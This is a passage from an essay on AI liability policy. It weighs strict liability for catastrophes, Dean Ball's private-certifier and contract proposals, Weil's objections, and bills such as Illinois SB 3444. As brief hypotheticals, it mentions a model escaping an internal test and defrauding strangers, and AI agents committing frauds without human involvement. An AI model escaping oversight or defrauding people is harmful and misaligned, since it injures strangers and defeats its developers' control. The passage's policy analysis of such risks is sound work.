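If AI will not cause a catastrophe, as some people argue when they oppose new liability, then liability for catastrophes would cost very little. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at one in a million. It would pay only if the catastrophe happened, and it could lose no more than its $100 billion, so by its own estimate the expected cost of strict liability is $100,000.

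This supports Weil's claim that liability needs no prior agreement about the risk, but only because liability leaves the estimate to the developer, who may get it wrong. If the true chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand but the developer believes it is one in a million, the developer will refuse a $50 million precaution that would remove the risk, however much money it has to lose. A regulator who believed the higher figure could order the precaution.

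A harmless developer would also have to pay for some parts of Weil's proposal. At the rates insurers mentioned to Trout for smaller policies, the required $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. If the chance of a claim were one in a million, a premium that covered only expected claims would be $2,000. The policy would also cover lesser disasters, so not all of the difference would be wasted. But Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects insurers to charge more when they cannot tell how dangerous a model is, and he welcomes this as an incentive for openness. The developer of a safe model that is hard to evaluate would also pay the higher premium.

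Near-miss damages could be an even larger mistake. If the chance of a catastrophe in the clinical trial example was one in a million rather than 0.2%, the $2 billion award was 2,000 times too large. The developer would have owed nothing if its model had hurt nobody. Innocent companies also have to defend themselves in court, as Du Pont did over jaw implants.

Doubt about the risk is a good reason to oppose compulsory insurance and near-miss damages, but a poor one for opposing compensation after a catastrophe.

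### Ball's history of product liability

Dean Ball has a different worry, that liability for catastrophes might not stay limited to catastrophes. He bases his argument on the history of American product liability, which he summarizes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Before the mid-twentieth century, people injured by a product usually had to rely on a warranty, which often disclaimed most liability, or prove negligence, which was very difficult. Legal scholars then used economic arguments to persuade courts that manufacturers should pay for the injuries their products cause. In 1964, the American Law Institute, the private body that writes the Restatements, endorsed strict liability for defective products, and most states adopted it within a few years.

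By the 1980s, vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care centres and town governments were struggling to afford or find insurance. Ball blames the uncertainty created by the new liability rules. In the first part of his essay for Hyperdimensional, he called the "liability revolution" a failure. When a reader mentioned safer products, he said he could not prove that it had failed.

Ball concludes that limits on liability rarely last. Courts built most of the modern system without a legislative vote. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he warns that even a carefully drafted compromise could fail, because the history of liability is one of "gradually eroding definitions and conceptual dams". A legislature might make developers strictly liable only for disasters that kill 100 people, and within twenty years the same rule might cover one patient's wrong diagnosis.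 Developers would then have reason to withhold useful answers, as Ramakrishnan describes.

Liability has also narrowed at times. In the late 1990s, the American Law Institute replaced strict liability for badly designed products with a test that weighs a design's risks against its benefits, which is closer to negligence. Ball overlooked this change in the first part of his essay and corrected himself in the second. States have also capped damages and demanded better scientific evidence, and he thinks these reforms have made the system more predictable.

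Ball's argument is stronger against asking courts to extend strict liability to AI, one of Weil's suggestions, than against a statute with fixed thresholds, like the Future of Life Institute's bill. Judges expanded product liability by extending doctrines that other judges had made, but a court cannot read "100 deaths" in a statute as one death. A later legislature could still lower the number, and a judge might cite the statute as evidence that all advanced AI is abnormally dangerous.

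Ball also argues against leaving tort law alone. He calls defending the status quo the riskiest choice for the industry, because a court could end it at any time. Software developers have mostly escaped tort suits because their products rarely cause physical injury directly and their contracts disclaim liability. But no statute guarantees this protection for software in general, and Ball thinks it is weakening. For example, courts allowed a suit against Snap over a feature that displayed users' speed and that plaintiffs linked to car crashes.

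### Contracts in place of lawsuits

Ball considers two compromises in which developers would gain protection from lawsuits, either by accepting a regulator or by following the industry's best practices. He also sketches a more unusual system based on contracts.

Under that system, AI agents acting for the developer and its customer would negotiate who pays for which harms each time a business used an AI system. A developer might promise a florist millions of dollars in protection but offer a hospital much less. Legislators could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish enough about their models for customers to judge the risks. In return, developers would be immune from tort claims.

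Contracts could work well for harm to the customer, who can refuse bad terms or pay for better ones. But as one of Ball's readers pointed out, the main dispute over AI liability concerns strangers who have no contract with the developer. Ball suggests that the contracts could also compensate strangers. Neither the developer nor the customer has much reason to pay for this unless the law requires it, and a legislature that decided how much strangers should receive would be writing a liability rule.

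Ball acknowledges that his system probably would not cover catastrophes, such as a pandemic that a drug company accidentally starts while using an AI scientist. He thinks liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent such events, because managers tend to avoid thinking about them. As these risks become better understood, he would consider shared insurance like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards limited to catastrophic risks.

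### Private certifiers

Ball developed the idea of protection in exchange for oversight more fully in his 2025 paper. A legislature would set up a commission to license private certifiers with technical skill and independence from the industry. Each certifier would write its own safety and security standards. Developers could choose whether to join, and a certifier would audit each participating developer once a year.

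A certified developer would be immune from tort suits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The immunity would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escaped from an internal test and defrauded strangers. Nor would it protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball would accept a weaker version in which the immunity ended above a certain amount of harm, perhaps $500 million. Above that amount, a court might presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise.

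Ball limits the immunity to misuse because he regards AI as a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company that carried the call. Intelligence has even more uses than a telephone network, so Ball thinks almost any misuse of it could count as foreseeable. He compares a developer to someone who discovers a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence and sells the water, and he asks whether the seller should be responsible for everything humans then do.

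Under a negligence rule, the seller would be liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. The comparison with telephones also has limits, since an AI model can help plan the fraud, which a phone company doesn't do, and the developer can train the model to refuse. Ball relies on this difference elsewhere in the paper. He writes that if AI agents committed 10,000 frauds in a day, developers could often deal with the problem more efficiently than the police, and it would be unjust to leave the whole cost to taxpayers. His case for immunity therefore depends on whether certifiers would make developers take the precautions that lawsuits are meant to encourage.

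Because certification is voluntary, a certifier can require only precautions that cost a developer less than the liability it avoids by joining. Suppose customer misuse could cause the $200 billion catastrophe in the earlier examples, and an uncertified developer would certainly lose in court. The table shows which standards two developers would accept, leaving out the certifier's fee.

| Developer's assets | Cheapest choice without certification | Basic standard | Advanced standard | Comprehensive standard |
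| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 billion | Basic precautions, $60 million in total | Joins for $10 million | Joins for $50 million | Stays out |
| $100 billion | Comprehensive precautions, $300 million in total | Joins for $10 million | Joins for $50 million | Joins for $200 million |

A certifier that applied the advanced standard would improve the smaller developer's conduct and cut the expected harm to the public from $2 billion to $1 billion. Certification also has an advantage over negligence, because the developer would know in advance what it had to do and would not depend on a jury that had seen the disaster. The immunity also covers everyday lawsuits over misuse, so developers might accept somewhat stricter standards than the table suggests.

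With a certifier that applied the basic standard, the richer developer would drop from comprehensive precautions to basic ones, and expected harm would rise from $200 million to $2 billion. If both kinds of certifier had licences, both developers would save money by choosing the lenient one.

### Who chooses the certifier

Weil, by then at the University of Houston Law Center, objects mainly that developers would choose and pay the organizations that certify them, as securities issuers chose and paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies competed for issuers' business, which gave them a reason to give generous ratings. He thinks immunity makes the problem worse, because developers would look only for precautions that earn it.

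Ball anticipated the danger. If a certifier ignored its clients' failures, the commission could take away its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose immunity. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax, since it could lose its own immunity after another client's disaster.

The threat of losing the licence may be weaker than it looks if the loss would end immunity only for later harms. The richer developer could then move to the certifier with the comprehensive standard and pay the same $200 million it would have paid at the start, having saved $190 million in the meantime. The threat becomes serious if the developer also loses immunity for the disaster that exposed the certifier. A 1% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, far more than the developer saves by using the lenient certifier. But developers would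 then value the immunity less, because it could disappear when they needed it most, and fewer would join.

The commission might also hesitate to act if most of the industry used the same certifier. Weil adds that the commission would need enough expertise to overrule the certifiers' technical judgments. Ball proposes private certifiers largely because he doubts that a government agency could keep up with the technology.

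Weil would make insurers the certifiers instead. He points to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they lost money when faulty wiring burned down buildings. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but the market rewards honest testing because the people who buy the products are also the ones who might be injured. Frontier AI, by contrast, could injure people who never bought anything from the developer.

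An insurer has a better reason than a paid auditor to measure ordinary risks accurately. But Weil concedes that for the largest catastrophes, an insurer would have no more at stake than an auditor, because it could not pay for them either. He would require insurers to disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the extreme risks. His alternative therefore also needs a capable government agency for the risks that matter most here.

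### Certification in legislation

Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, has turned his plan into a model bill. It backed California's SB 813, which would have protected developers from tort suits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. Weil reported in July 2026 that SB 813 had failed that session, that a Virginia commission was to study the idea, and that members of the House had introduced the FRONTIER Act. The act would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors, who would report to federal officials. Participation would be compulsory, unlike in Ball's plan.

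Connecticut has gone furthest, passing a broad AI law in May 2026 that includes a pilot programme for private verifiers. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five of them to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Weil says certification will help a company in court but will not protect it completely. The pilot begins on 1 July 2027, BABL AI reports, so there is no evidence from it yet on whether competing verifiers become lenient. Even after it begins, checking compliance with privacy law will reveal little about how well verifiers judge the risk of a catastrophe.

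### Illinois SB 3444

In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which would have protected developers from liability without involving a certifier. It covered "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release, would have been liable for such harms only if it had caused them intentionally or recklessly.

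The Future of Life Institute's bill has similar thresholds but would instead make developers strictly liable for harms of that size. Under SB 3444, a careless developer could have owed $900 million for causing $900 million of damage but nothing for causing $1 billion.

The bill covered only two kinds of critical harm. One was harm from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that an AI model helped create or use. The other was harm from a model doing, with no meaningful human involvement, something that would be a crime if a person did it. In the electricity attack, which causes $2 billion of damage, the bill would have protected the developer if the model had acted by itself, but would have left the developer's ordinary liability in place if the criminals had directed each step.

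The bill would have affected incentives much as a lenient certifier would, except that the developer would have written the standard itself. The richer developer in the table could have published a protocol that promised only basic precautions, and followed it. Courts might have called some very weak protocols reckless, but Anat Lior, an assistant professor of law at Drexel University, told Fortune that the bill was "setting the bar very low". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) also reports that Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

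OpenAI supported the bill, which its sponsor had called "an initiative of OpenAI", and Anthropic opposed it. In April 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company liked the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the protection from liability. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that she said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it contributed to common safety standards, and had said nothing about the protection.

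The explanation is hard to accept, because developers had to publish a protocol and a report only if they wanted the protection. If legislators had removed the protection, the bill would have required nothing of developers.

SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires independent audits. Zimmermann (2026) notes in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed that bill before it passed.
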